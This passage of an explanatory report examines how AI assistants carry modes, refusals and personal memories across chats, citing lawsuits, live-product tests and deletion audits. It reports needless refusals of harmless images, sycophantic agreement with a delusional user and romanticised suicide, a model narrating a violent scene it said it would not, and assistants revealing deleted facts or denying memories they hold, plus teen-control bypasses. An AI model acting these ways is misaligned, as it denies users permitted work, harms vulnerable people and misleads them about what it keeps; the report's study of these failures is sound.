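OpenAI said it was deeply saddened and that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. The Journal found that, in the public chats, ChatGPT had suggested emergency services when he said he had been poisoned. After the Journal's enquiry, OpenAI announced plans for an update to help keep people in distress grounded in reality.

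Two lawsuits followed, alleging different faults. First County Bank, the executor for Adams, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The bank alleges that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to reject users' false premises and instructed it to keep conversations going when danger arose, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). If so, the ordinary rules were too weak, and the problem could arise in a user's first chat. Soelberg's estate sued later that month with a claim about carryover. Its lawyers' summary, Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, alleges that ChatGPT used memory to build on his ideas over time, and that this, combined with its habit of agreeing with him, deepened his psychosis.

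Both accounts could be true, but neither has been established. OpenAI told Courthouse News that it would review the bank's filings and was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. A February 2026 order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) dealt with a procedural matter, a petition to coordinate the bank's suit with others in California.

### Memory as a suspect

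Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's memory too. In *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, Harrison Dupré describes the suit over Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man who died by suicide after long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges that GPT-4o stored and used information across chats to create "deeper intimacy". In logs of his last conversation, ChatGPT refers to earlier ones about his childhood and interests while helping him romanticize death.

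These logs are better evidence of carryover than anything public about Soelberg, because they show particular details crossing from one chat to another. But recalling a childhood memory breaks no content rule. The harmful part was how ChatGPT treated suicide, and blaming the memory feature for that would require showing that ChatGPT would have responded more safely to the same messages without the recalled details. PPC Land reported that in another suit, parents who blame ChatGPT's drug advice for their son's death list persistent memory first among five design features they call dangerous. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. It defends its safety work and says its newer models flatter users less.

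Some of the most useful accounts are less serious. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, mentioned his divorce to ChatGPT while planning summer travel. For months afterwards, ChatGPT kept bringing unrelated conversations back to his marriage. He complained to it directly, but it "wouldn't let go of it". Another user said ChatGPT kept recommending British-style pubs he didn't want to visit.

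Neither man had entered a permissive mode, so this isn't permissive residue, but it does show how a failed reset can feel to a user. Del Rosario seems to have treated his complaint as a switch, while the stored information, wherever it was, remained available. The thriller writer's notes could turn up in a bedtime story in the same way, though mentioning a subject is very different from breaking a content rule about it.

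Harrison Dupré also spoke to people who say their own or a spouse's delusions began around the April 2025 memory update. Two husbands who talked by phone found that their marriages had both begun to break down around then. The timing is suggestive, but in late April OpenAI also released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that the company soon had to scale it back, which means anyone whose trouble began that spring encountered both changes within weeks. Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur who was obsessed with ChatGPT for six months, said he had no logical explanation "other than the long-term memory". He thought ChatGPT took on a religious tone because he had told it a great deal about his religious upbringing.

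### From a case to a cause

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. If the user's account is accurate, Ani appeared in Kids Mode, which means the mode's restrictions were incomplete. Gordon's logs show that personal details can carry over into a later conversation about suicide.

These reports can't be used to estimate how often leakage occurs because they have no denominator. Harrison Dupré counted more than 20 lawsuits over psychological harm, physical harm or death, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but dividing one number by the other would be meaningless. Most people who are harmed don't sue, many of the suits don't depend on memory, and nobody knows how many users tried to end a persona and succeeded. Repeated accounts of the same case also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The Soelberg case led to a newspaper investigation, two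 lawsuits and extensive coverage, all about one man's use of one product.

Reporting also favors failures that cause obvious harm. A sexualized character in a children's mode attracts press coverage, and a death may lead to a lawsuit. A user whose assistant won't discuss window catches because of a question about burglars last week is likely to try a search engine instead of reporting the problem. The absence from the table below of restrictive residue, where earlier restrictions persist after they should have ended, is therefore only weak evidence that it is rare.

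Identifying the carrier is even harder because the user sees only the answer. When a persona appears in a new chat, several carriers and the user's own opening message may all have contributed to it. The provider could resolve much of this uncertainty by producing the full input behind a particular answer, but it would still have to rerun the request without an item to learn whether that item mattered. The lawsuits might make some of these records public.

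The table sorts the main cases by their likeliest class. "Undetermined" covers cases in which the public evidence fits more than one explanation.

| Likely class | Case | Intended switch | What people saw | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive residue | None established | – | – | Alleged in the Soelberg and Gordon suits |
| Restrictive residue | None reported | – | – | – |
| Coverage failure | Ani in Grok, July 2025 | Kids Mode on, adult setting off | Ani stayed while Bad Rudi became milder | Users' posts |
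| Coverage failure | Grok's image generator, November 2025 to January 2026 | Kids Mode on | Sexualized images | Outside testing; a weak filter is also possible |
| Undetermined | Good Rudi in Grok, same period | Teen restrictions in force | Adult voices and explicit content in long chats | Outside testing, without rates |
| Undetermined | Google's AI search, July 2026 | SafeSearch set for a child | Failures on all five severe-harm tests | Outside testing; coverage failure or a weak mode |
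| Undetermined | Soelberg and ChatGPT, 2025 | New chats, if he opened them | A persona and continued agreement with delusions | Partial logs; the causal claim is an allegation |
| Undetermined | Gordon and ChatGPT | A new chat | Personal details from earlier chats in a conversation about suicide | Logs; the causal claim is an allegation |
| Undetermined | Del Rosario and ChatGPT | A request to drop the subject | Repeated references to his divorce | His own account; no content rule broken |

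## Tests of live products: refusals that persist and settings that fail to apply

None of the public cases clearly involves restrictive residue, but DeVilling (2026) produced it in ChatGPT almost every time. *The Violation State* describes 40 chats conducted by hand on ChatGPT's website on 14 November 2025, when the assistant identified itself as GPT-5.1.

### A refused watermark and a coffee cup

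Thirty of the chats began with a watermarked photograph from a property listing. DeVilling asked ChatGPT to remove the white text, and it refused. DeVilling then asked for a computer-generated recreation of the room that didn't copy the photograph, and ChatGPT refused again. DeVilling included the second request because, in earlier trials, ChatGPT had sometimes offered to make such a recreation and then declined to do it.

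Five harmless requests followed, always in the same order. The first four were for images of a modern kitchen, a cosy bedroom, an abstract pattern in blue and gold, and a coffee cup on a wooden table. The fifth was for a short program to calculate mortgage payments. The other ten chats were controls and began with these five requests.

ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests (96.7%) in the chats that began with the photograph, and none of the 40 in the control chats. It wrote the mortgage program in all 40 chats. It refused the coffee cup most often, in all 30 chats that began with the photograph, although a coffee cup has little to do with property or copyright. The four images it produced after the photograph were each in a different chat, so each of the 30 chats contained at least three needless refusals.

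DeVilling's significance test treats the 120 requests as independent, although a single cause could block all four requests in a chat. Counting chats is safer, and the result still holds. Needless refusals occurred in all 30 chats with the photograph and none of the 10 without it. If the opening made no difference, chance would produce that split about once in 850 million tries.

This difference of 97 percentage points is a measurement of restrictive residue. But the subtraction in section 1 requires a neutral history of similar length, and DeVilling's controls had no history.

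### What the missing control leaves open

The two groups differed in several ways. One had an uploaded photograph, two earlier requests and two refusals, and the other had none of these. DeVilling suggests that after a copyright refusal, ChatGPT may set a flag that blocks images for the rest of the chat, or that a safety filter may read the whole conversation and associate the coffee cup with the watermark. A third possibility is that the application passed the photograph to the image generator with every later request, as if the user were still editing it.

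The four successes are evidence against a simple on/off flag, which should have blocked everything, but a flag that only made the filter stricter could have let a few images through.

Two more groups of chats would have narrowed down the cause. In one, the tester would upload the same photograph and ask only what colour the walls were. In the other, ChatGPT would refuse an image request that involved no upload. An upload alone probably isn't the cause, because people often give ChatGPT a photograph and then ask for a picture of something else. But a visible watermark might be enough, even if nobody asked to remove it.

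According to DeVilling, ChatGPT offered its own explanation in 13 of the 30 chats. In one, it said that the problem wasn't kitchens and that the system was treating the new request as part of the earlier ones. A model can produce this explanation without any information about why a filter blocked the image, because the transcript shows a harmless request failing right after two refusals. In one of DeVilling's examples, ChatGPT didn't mention the earlier requests and only suggested asking for a completely original pattern.

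The refusals did not fade during the chats, the longest of which lasted 9.3 minutes from the first request to the last image attempt. DeVilling reports refusal rates of 97.5% in the first two minutes, 98.1% from two to five minutes and 96.4% after that. In 16 chats, ChatGPT also temporarily limited image generation. After the limit lifted, ChatGPT refused 47 of 48 requests.

The timing figures are less reliable than the main result. They add up to 117 refusals instead of 116. Elsewhere the paper refers to three successes instead of four, so the timing analysis probably uses an earlier count that missed one. A bigger problem is that DeVilling did not record times systematically in the first 20 chats, yet all 120 requests appear in the timing groups. One success also has an estimated time of 8 to 12 minutes, which may be later than the stated maximum. A miscount of one barely affects a 97-point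 difference, but the evidence that the effect doesn't fade depends on the accuracy of these records. DeVilling has published the transcripts, so others could recount them.

The only remedy DeVilling saw was starting a new chat, and repeated violations did not seem to make ChatGPT stricter with the account. Only the controls can provide evidence for these two points. In the other chats, DeVilling made harmless requests only after the refusals, so those chats couldn't show that a new chat started without the problem. If some of the controls followed photograph chats on the same account, their 40 successes are good evidence that a new session cleared the problem.

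The content rules stayed the same throughout the experiment, so it provides only indirect evidence about what happens when a setting changes. If the thriller writer were refused a gory book cover in the strict mode and then turned on the permissive setting in the same chat, whatever blocked the coffee cup might still block the cover. DeVilling did not test such a switch. The study also covers one product on one day, and by August 2026 OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6.

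### Complaints from users and a better control

Users have described the same pattern on OpenAI's community forum. *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image* reports that one blocked image made ChatGPT reject safe prompts for the rest of the chat, and that the same prompts worked in a new one. In the thread *TO OPENAI*, another user also reports that starting a new chat helps, but complains of days and even whole weeks without any images, which state confined to one chat can't explain.

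*Persistent 'Other Block Reason' error on Nano Banana Pro* (2026), a similar complaint about Google's image model, reports that the session locked after each block and a message told the user to clear the chat or start a new prompt. The blocks returned in new sessions whenever the user attached reference images, so the images or the way the service handled them were a likelier cause than leftover conversation state.

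These posts make it less likely that DeVilling's result was specific to one account, but they are not replications because none of them includes a control chat.

The closest controlled experiment is Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which used text to test nine commercial models in August 2026 through developer APIs rather than consumer apps. Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for less.

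Jordan wrote 60 borderline questions, each asking for one institution of a given kind that deserved a particular criticism. Jordan asked each model every question ten times in each of four situations: at the start of a chat, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after the model had refused a more extreme version of the request, and after it had refused an extreme request on another topic. Two other models judged the answers, and Jordan counted an answer as compliant only if both agreed.

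The table gives the share of compliant answers for four of the nine models in the first three situations.

| Model | Start of a chat | After a harmless question | After refusing a more extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Three of these models seem stricter after a refusal than at the start of a chat, but none of the eight models is stricter after a refusal than after a harmless question. For Gemini, almost the whole drop from 24.7% appears after one harmless question. A tester who used only fresh chats as controls, as DeVilling did, would have attributed the drop to the refusal.

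The test with an unrelated refusal is closer to the case of a watermark request followed by a coffee cup request. Compared with a fresh chat, the unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance on five models but raised it by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5. Jordan reports the largest drop as 30.5 points, on Haiku 4.5. Haiku's compliance rate in a fresh chat was only 29.8%, so the comparison must use a different baseline or contain an error. The experiment also didn't include a harmless question on an unrelated topic, so it can't separate the effect of the refusal from that of changing the subject.

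Jordan's result doesn't account for DeVilling's. Jordan's models already tended to refuse the borderline questions, so a small influence could change many answers. In DeVilling's case, ChatGPT drew the coffee cup in every control chat and kept writing the mortgage program after the refusals. A filter or some part of the image feature therefore seems a more likely cause than a general tendency to refuse in the language model.

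### Thirteen years old on an adult account

In DeVilling's chats, two requests about one photograph were enough to block nearly every later image. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) found the opposite problem. They repeatedly gave ChatGPT information that should have changed its mode, but the mode stayed the same.

This happened on the adult accounts from section 1 that never moved to the teen mode. The accounts had a registered age of 19, but the testers used them as young adolescents might, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats over seven days, both during and after school hours. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing rides from a parent. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this and sometimes repeated the age correctly.

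The language model can read "I'm 13" in the transcript and acknowledge it in its answers, but OpenAI's separate age estimate sets the mode. The Institute points out that a parent who saw ChatGPT address a child as a 13-year-old could easily assume that the protections were on. The account settings are a better place to check because, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, they show whether OpenAI treats the user as under 18.

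OpenAI disputes that this was a failure. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that the company says it deliberately looks for several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. The Institute's test lasted one week, so it can't show whether the accounts would have switched later. It does show that a child can spend a week on an adult account and say "I'm 13" without being switched to the teen mode.

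OpenAI's caution is partly reasonable, because if one sentence could change the mode, an adult writing dialogue for a 13-year-old character might lose access to adult features. But a user who says they are 13 in chat after chat, and asks for help with middle-school homework, is giving more than one signal of their age.

OpenAI also said that users receive extra content protections during its assessment, though weaker than those in the teen mode. The Institute saw no extra protections. Both could be right if the interim protections cover subjects that the testers didn't raise on those accounts, since the prompts described in the Institute's assessment were mostly about ordinary adolescent life. Matched prompts on a 19-year-old's account with no signs of youth would have helped settle this.

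### Controls tied to a message or a chat

Study mode makes ChatGPT guide a student with hints and questions instead of giving the answer. It is not a content filter, but it shows that where an application keeps a mode affects how easily a user can leave it.

A parent can set Study Hours in ChatGPT, during which new chats start in Study mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT turned the mode on by putting "@study" at the start of the teenager's messages. The teenager could delete the prefix and send the question to ordinary ChatGPT. After one deletion, Study mode stayed off for the rest of the chat, and ChatGPT completed every assignment the testers gave it.

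Fried reports that OpenAI confirmed it had included the exit intentionally, after consulting teenagers and education experts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also states that Study Hours doesn't restrict access to ChatGPT and doesn't apply to projects or to GPTs, the customized versions of the assistant. A parent who turns on the setting therefore chooses only how some chats start, which may be reasonable but isn't what the name "Study Hours" suggests.

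The teen version also introduced a pop-up that offers "Show me the answer" as an alternative to tutoring. It appeared in 43% of answers on a 13-year-old's account during Study Hours and in 90% on a 17-year-old's account in Study mode. With Study mode off, a homework reminder suggesting Study mode appeared in 91% of the tests, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80, up from about 80% of the time before the launch.

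In nearly 2,000 prompts on the teen version, the testers saw only two break reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders apparently depend on a message count that restarts with each chat. Opening a new chat fixed DeVilling's blocked images, but here a teenager who keeps opening new chats could use ChatGPT all afternoon without a reminder.

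Quiet Hours, which shut a teenager out of ChatGPT altogether, offered no prefix to delete. Changing the device's time zone got around them.

### Parental alerts and the three-hour delay

OpenAI can alert a linked parent to signs of suicide risk, self-harm or disordered eating. To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no alert arrived.

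The only alerts in the assessment came from two 13-year-olds' accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from the first account, and psychiatrists judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the second account, including 251 of that kind. These led to two more alerts, both within an hour of testing on crisis topics.

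The Institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of a single conversation. If so, the alert system relies on state that persists across chats and is most likely to miss a teenager's first disclosure.

OpenAI offered another explanation in a statement to ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026), saying that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were active. While reviewing a draft of the assessment, the company had told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It later added the delay to its help pages, currently worded as "up to a few hours".

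The Institute checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and stood by its interpretation. It did not say how many were in each group, and the strength of its evidence depends on those counts. If six accounts had been linked long enough, no alerts in six conversations would still be compatible with a system that catches up to 39% of such conversations (95% upper bound). That rate would be poor for a safety feature, but it would not mean that the system ignores new accounts.

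The older accounts also had far more chances to trigger an alert. Their 792 crisis-level prompts produced four alerts, or about one for every 200. If each such prompt had the same small chance of triggering an alert, regardless of history, most alerts would still come from accounts with hundreds of them. OpenAI also has trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before it notifies a parent, so human review may explain some of the delay. Accumulated history may still affect alerts, but a fair test would run the same new conversation on two old accounts, one full of homework and the other full of distress.

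### Sexual roleplay and the switch nobody tested

ChatGPT refused all of the Institute's requests for romantic or sexual roleplay on teen accounts. It had also refused them all before the launch, so the result can't be attributed to the new version. But when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?" without announcing a roleplay, ChatGPT answered as if it were the teenager's partner.

Safeguards against violent roleplay were weaker than those against explicit sexual roleplay. In one test, ChatGPT said it wouldn't act out a scene in which someone threatens self-harm with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence. This broke OpenAI's guidance for under-18s without any switch from an adult mode, so a carryover test would have to subtract such failures as part of its baseline. Explicit sexual roleplay would make a better test, because a single failure after a switch would stand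 out against a baseline of refusals.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before the launch, from 13 July to 17 August 2026, and after it, from 25 August to 28 September, so a change in the underlying model could be mistaken for an effect of the teen mode. For prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed hotlines appearing more often to under-18s over the period. The Institute did not test voice or image generation, and all its accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its parent group receives money from OpenAI, but the Institute says it has full editorial independence, and its rating of "Unacceptable Risk" was unfavourable to OpenAI.

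Nobody has run the most useful test for leakage, which is to have an adult account with a long permissive history moved into the teen mode and compare its answers with those from a new teen account. Such moves do happen, and the account stays active. OpenAI's list of changes includes stronger safeguards, limits on some features and the removal of advertisements, but does not mention deleting old chats or memories.

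The result of this test is also harder to interpret in an old chat. OpenAI cautions that some changes to parental controls may apply only to new conversations, while existing ones keep their previous settings. It doesn't specify which controls work this way. If "Reduce sensitive content" is one of them, a parent could turn it back on and last night's thriller chat would still follow the looser rules. Another violent chapter in that chat would then be a coverage failure, because the stricter setting would not have applied to it.

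## Audits of what remains after memory is deleted

The thriller writer could delete every chat and saved memory before handing an account to a child. Outsiders can't easily check whether this works, because an assistant that answers "I don't know" may still have the information. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tried to check this for ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

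### Two invented people on five products

The testers invented two people and gave them values for 83 personal attributes, from dates of birth and credit card numbers to illnesses, divorces and drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, so that if an assistant produced one, it had probably come from the account. In some accounts, the testers included the facts in everyday tasks, such as drafting an email, without asking the assistant to remember them. In others, they pasted in documents that contained cues such as "remember", then asked the assistant to summarize or rewrite the text.

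The testers then questioned each product with all memory in place, after deleting the chat history, and after deleting both the chats and the saved memories. They waited 48 hours after deletion before asking again. In some prompts, they asked directly whether the assistant remembered an attribute and, if so, what its exact value was. In others, they demanded the value urgently, invented an emergency or set a task that required it. The audit took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, and the testers used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer gave the true value. The audit does not cover Grok, the assistant with the widest range of modes, because its defences against bots blocked the testers' software.

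The table shows how often each product answered a direct question correctly. The approximate figures for Replika are worked out from the five-product averages.

| Product | Everyday tasks: chats deleted, memory kept | Everyday tasks: everything deleted | Pasted text: chats deleted, memory kept | Pasted text: everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
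| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

After the testers had deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still answered more than a quarter of the direct questions correctly. Its answers included one person's ulcerative colitis, a work visa approval, an estrangement from parents and drug use. Indirect prompts got fewer correct answers, 6.4% after everyday tasks and 9.9% after pasted text. But they got correct answers from Gemini 2.9% of the time in the condition where direct questions got none, so every product gave at least some correct answers.

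Oddly, deleting Copilot's saved memories after everyday tasks barely changed its answers, while deleting them after pasted text removed almost everything. This may be because the deletion failed or was delayed on some accounts. Each figure is based on only two invented people, so one such account could change it a lot.

Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the testers could only repeat the steps for deleting chats. The rate still fell from 10.3% to zero. The testers took the same steps both times, so a different deletion option can't explain the drop, but the extra time might.

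### Guesses, delays and missing controls

Some of the correct answers could be guesses. A rare surname is hard to guess, but marital status, sex and diet have only a few common values. Some questions may also give away part of the answer. If an assistant replies to a question about "my job promotion" by congratulating the user on a recent promotion, it may have learned of it from the question. Life events had the second-highest rate of disclosure after deletion, at 20.0%, behind everyday tasks, while identifiers such as passport numbers had much lower rates. Guessing would produce this pattern, but so would the products' tendency to store fewer identifiers in the first place.

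The best check would be to ask the same questions on new accounts that had never received the facts. Jarin and colleagues describe no such controls. They had a label for confidently wrong answers, which guessing should produce in large numbers, but they did not report how often they used it.

The rate of lucky answers can vary widely with the questions. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) questioned two small OpenAI models that had no memory of the facts. An automated judge marked 32.5% and 35% of their answers correct on a set of facts about invented authors, but only 1% and 1.7% on a set of everyday personal facts. ChatGPT's 26.7% would be unremarkable compared with the first set of rates, but strong evidence of surviving memory compared with the second.

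FORGETMENOT's results favour the second reading, at least for Copilot. After full deletion, Copilot answered only 1.9% of the questions correctly when the details had come from pasted text, compared with 23.8% when they had come from everyday tasks. Both sets of questions concerned the same invented people, so guessing probably accounts for no more than about two points of the 23.8%. ChatGPT has no comparably low result to stand in for a control. But one of the indirect prompts demanded "just the value", which should encourage guessing, and the indirect prompts still produced fewer correct answers than the direct questions. Ulcerative colitis is also so specific that it is an unlikely guess.

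Replika's figures are harder to trust. In the everyday-task condition, it withheld the requested value in about three-quarters of its answers after deletion and gave the correct one in about an eighth. The remaining eighth may include many invented values. A companion app that plays along with its user could easily claim to remember an anxious period it has no record of.

The automated judge is a smaller problem because it agreed with human reviewers on 99% of a 500-answer sample. Its errors can't explain ChatGPT's result, but they could explain Claude's 0.6%, which is smaller than the judge's error rate.

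The 48-hour wait matters more because the testers may have found material that was still waiting to be deleted. When a user turns off chat-history recall, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. If information from deleted chats follows a similar timetable, the result would still matter to a parent who hands over the account the next day, but it would not show that the facts remain permanently. Asking again after 31 days would have helped to settle whether they do.

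The testers may also have missed a copy. They used ChatGPT's controls for deleting all chats and all saved memories, but in June OpenAI also listed the memory summary and archived chats among the places to clear. If the test accounts had a memory summary that the testers didn't clear, the result reflects confusing controls more than a failed deletion, though the effect on the user is the same.

All the accounts were on free plans, and memory features vary by plan. The products have also changed since then. By August, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* stated that Claude never stores government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even for users who allow it to remember sensitive topics.

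I think that deletion reduces what these assistants can recall, but that some products can still recall some facts at least two days later. I am much less confident in the exact percentages, and the ranking of the five products might change in a repeat with more invented people.

### Memory that the settings page doesn't show

FORGETMENOT suggests that an empty memory page after a reset is weak reassurance. After everyday tasks, with the chats deleted but saved memory kept, ChatGPT's memory page showed 39.8% of the 83 attributes, but ChatGPT revealed 71.1% at least once when asked about them individually. Gemini and Copilot showed the user none of the attributes but revealed 30.1% and 34.9%, respectively. For Claude, both figures were 25.3%. The gap between the attributes shown and those revealed averaged 21.2 percentage points across the five products.

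Asking the assistant what it remembers was no better. ChatGPT named only 31.3% of the attributes when asked this general question. In another test, Copilot denied having a birth date when asked for it directly, then supplied it in response to an indirect prompt.

The real gap may be smaller than these figures. Jarin and colleagues counted an attribute as stored if the assistant revealed it even once, so a single lucky guess was enough. Some of the hidden material may also be remnants of deleted chats rather than notes the provider keeps out of sight. But the thriller writer can't tell the remnants from the notes either, and can't delete an entry the page doesn't list.

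### Why deleting a message can leave its content behind

Even a deletion that works as designed can miss information, because the assistant has already used it elsewhere. Ohrimenko illustrates this with a chat of eight messages. The user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the model confirms it in message 2. Messages 4 and 8 answer other questions, but a reader can infer the city from them, as they could from a suggestion to jog along the Seine. If the user deletes messages 1 and 2, the model can still infer the city.

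Dropping old messages from the input doesn't prevent leakage. In another version of the chat, the model received only the five most recent messages each time. By message 8, the input no longer included message 1, but the model's own answers had carried the location forward. The input still contained message 4, which the model had written when message 1 was in its input.

Ohrimenko therefore defines what a full deletion of message m must remove, its dependence set:

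Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every message m′ that the model wrote with m in its input

The rule applies repeatedly, so it also covers answers based on earlier answers. In an ordinary chat, the model reads the whole transcript each time, so the set contains every reply after m. Deleting one sentence near the start would mean deleting almost everything the assistant wrote.

To avoid this, Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM, which gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages per request and records which ones it used. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM uses this record to remove every answer that depended on that message. In a test on 100 sets of personal facts, the model correctly answered 2.5% of questions about deleted facts, close to the rate for a model without memory. Models that kept the whole conversation and were only asked to forget still answered 96% and 98.5% correctly.

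One of those models answered 95% of the questions about invented authors correctly after the request, up from 89% before. Ohrimenko suggests that the request repeated the fact and placed it closer to the question. An instruction such as "Forget that you were playing a ruthless hitman" has the same drawback, because it mentions the hitman again in the transcript.

Ohrimenko also demonstrates the problem with one example from each of three consumer products. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot did so even after the user had also removed the fact from its saved memories, because the chat still contained it. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its remaining answers still revealed the fact.

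Summaries can carry information in the same way. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, a secret code, summarizing its stored messages and deleting the message that contained the code. A single question then recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of codes. Matched copies of the system, a kind of control that FORGETMENOT lacks, went through the same steps without receiving the code and never produced it.

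The summaries in this test were word-for-word copies of the messages, so the result shows little more than that a surviving copy is readable. In a more informative follow-up, the researchers stored the three parts of a code in separate records, so the complete code appeared nowhere. The rule for joining the parts was public, and three models still reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Deleting every record that came from the original message reduced recovery to zero, but the test system had a perfect list of those records.

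Most memory systems don't use such a list to carry a deletion through. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, describes a tool that lets users delete the memory object they can see but leaves the summaries and search indexes built from it in place. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), when an AI agent has drawn a general lesson from past tasks, deleting the memory behind it leaves the lesson unchanged, although the agent may never retrieve the lesson again.

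Saleh and colleagues also found that an audit can restore the deleted information it tests for. When they let Qwen save a recovered code back to memory, it produced the code in a later session in all 76 cases, compared with 64 of 76 without saving. The effect was weaker or absent in the other two models. If memory stayed on while the FORGETMENOT testers asked their questions, a fact that the model produced once could have been saved as a new memory and been counted again in a later session.

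### Asking the assistant to forget

Many users never open the settings page and instead tell the assistant to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such requests on six memory systems that developers can add to a language model. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long conversations with 135 requests to forget. Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests, so a system gets credit for forgetting only if it would otherwise have remembered.

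For most of the systems, the request to forget changed nothing in memory. The simplest one stored the request alongside everything else the user had said. Another, SimpleMem, compresses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them, so a later request can't change them. When a third, Mem0, failed, its answers usually repeated word for word the value it was supposed to have forgotten.

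No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard was strict. A system had to withhold the fact when asked ordinary questions and five kinds of trick question, while still answering unrelated questions about the same user. On ordinary questions alone, the memory systems withheld the fact between 7.1% and 40.6% of the time, depending on the system and its underlying model.

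Some systems deleted information they should have kept. With one model, LangMem had the best forgetting score of the six systems but kept only 20% of the unrelated facts, and it deleted a street address without being asked to. In a mode switch, the same error might remove the child's name and reading level along with the thriller.

The systems did best when the user replaced an old fact with a new one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. However, the old value often remained in memory, and trick questions got the systems to reveal it. Similarly, if a user tells an assistant to stop being a hard-boiled narrator and become a gentle storyteller, the assistant could adopt the new manner at once while the old description stays in storage.

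These results don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude, whose providers build their own memory systems and offer deletion controls outside the chat. But the results show that an assistant's promise to forget is poor evidence that anything has changed.

### Removing an exchange but not all its influence

Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tried to make the key-value cache of Google's open model Gemma 3 easier to edit. The cache holds the numbers the model stores as it reads, and Ramesh modified the model to label each entry with the exchange it came from. To delete an exchange, the system excludes its entries and recalculates how much weight the remaining ones receive.

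Deleting the facts from memory worked much better than instructing the model to forget them. Ramesh asked 18 questions about the facts, 200 times each. With the facts in memory, the exact answer appeared at least once for all 18 questions, with or without the instruction to forget. After the deletion, it appeared for three questions, the same three that a model without the facts could guess.

The edit still left a trace because the model computed the remaining later entries while it could still read the deleted exchange. A statistical test that compared answer probabilities could often distinguish an edited memory from one that had never held the facts. It scored between 0.53 and 0.73 for the 16 records tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. In some longer conversations, the edit made the deleted answer less likely than if the model had never seen it, which is also detectable.

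A simpler remedy for ordinary assistants is to rerun the model on the remaining text. In a timing test with a simplified version of the edit, rerunning the unmodified model took 0.7 seconds, while the edit took 25.1 seconds. Standard caches already require this recalculation, so Ramesh's trace is mainly a concern for designs that keep old cache entries after deleting the text they were computed from.

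Running the model again without the deleted exchange doesn't remove copies of the deleted information elsewhere in the text. In 96 longer conversations, a model that reread everything except the deleted exchange still gave the deleted answer 13 times, compared with 15 after the edit and 54 after an instruction to forget. The remaining text or the model's general knowledge could have supplied those 13 answers.

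### From a fact to a persona

All these audits and deletion experiments examine facts, such as where someone lives or how many bicycles they own. None of them stored a persona or a permission, deleted it and checked how the assistant behaved afterwards. Any claim about whether a villain persona or permission to write gore survives a memory reset is therefore an inference.

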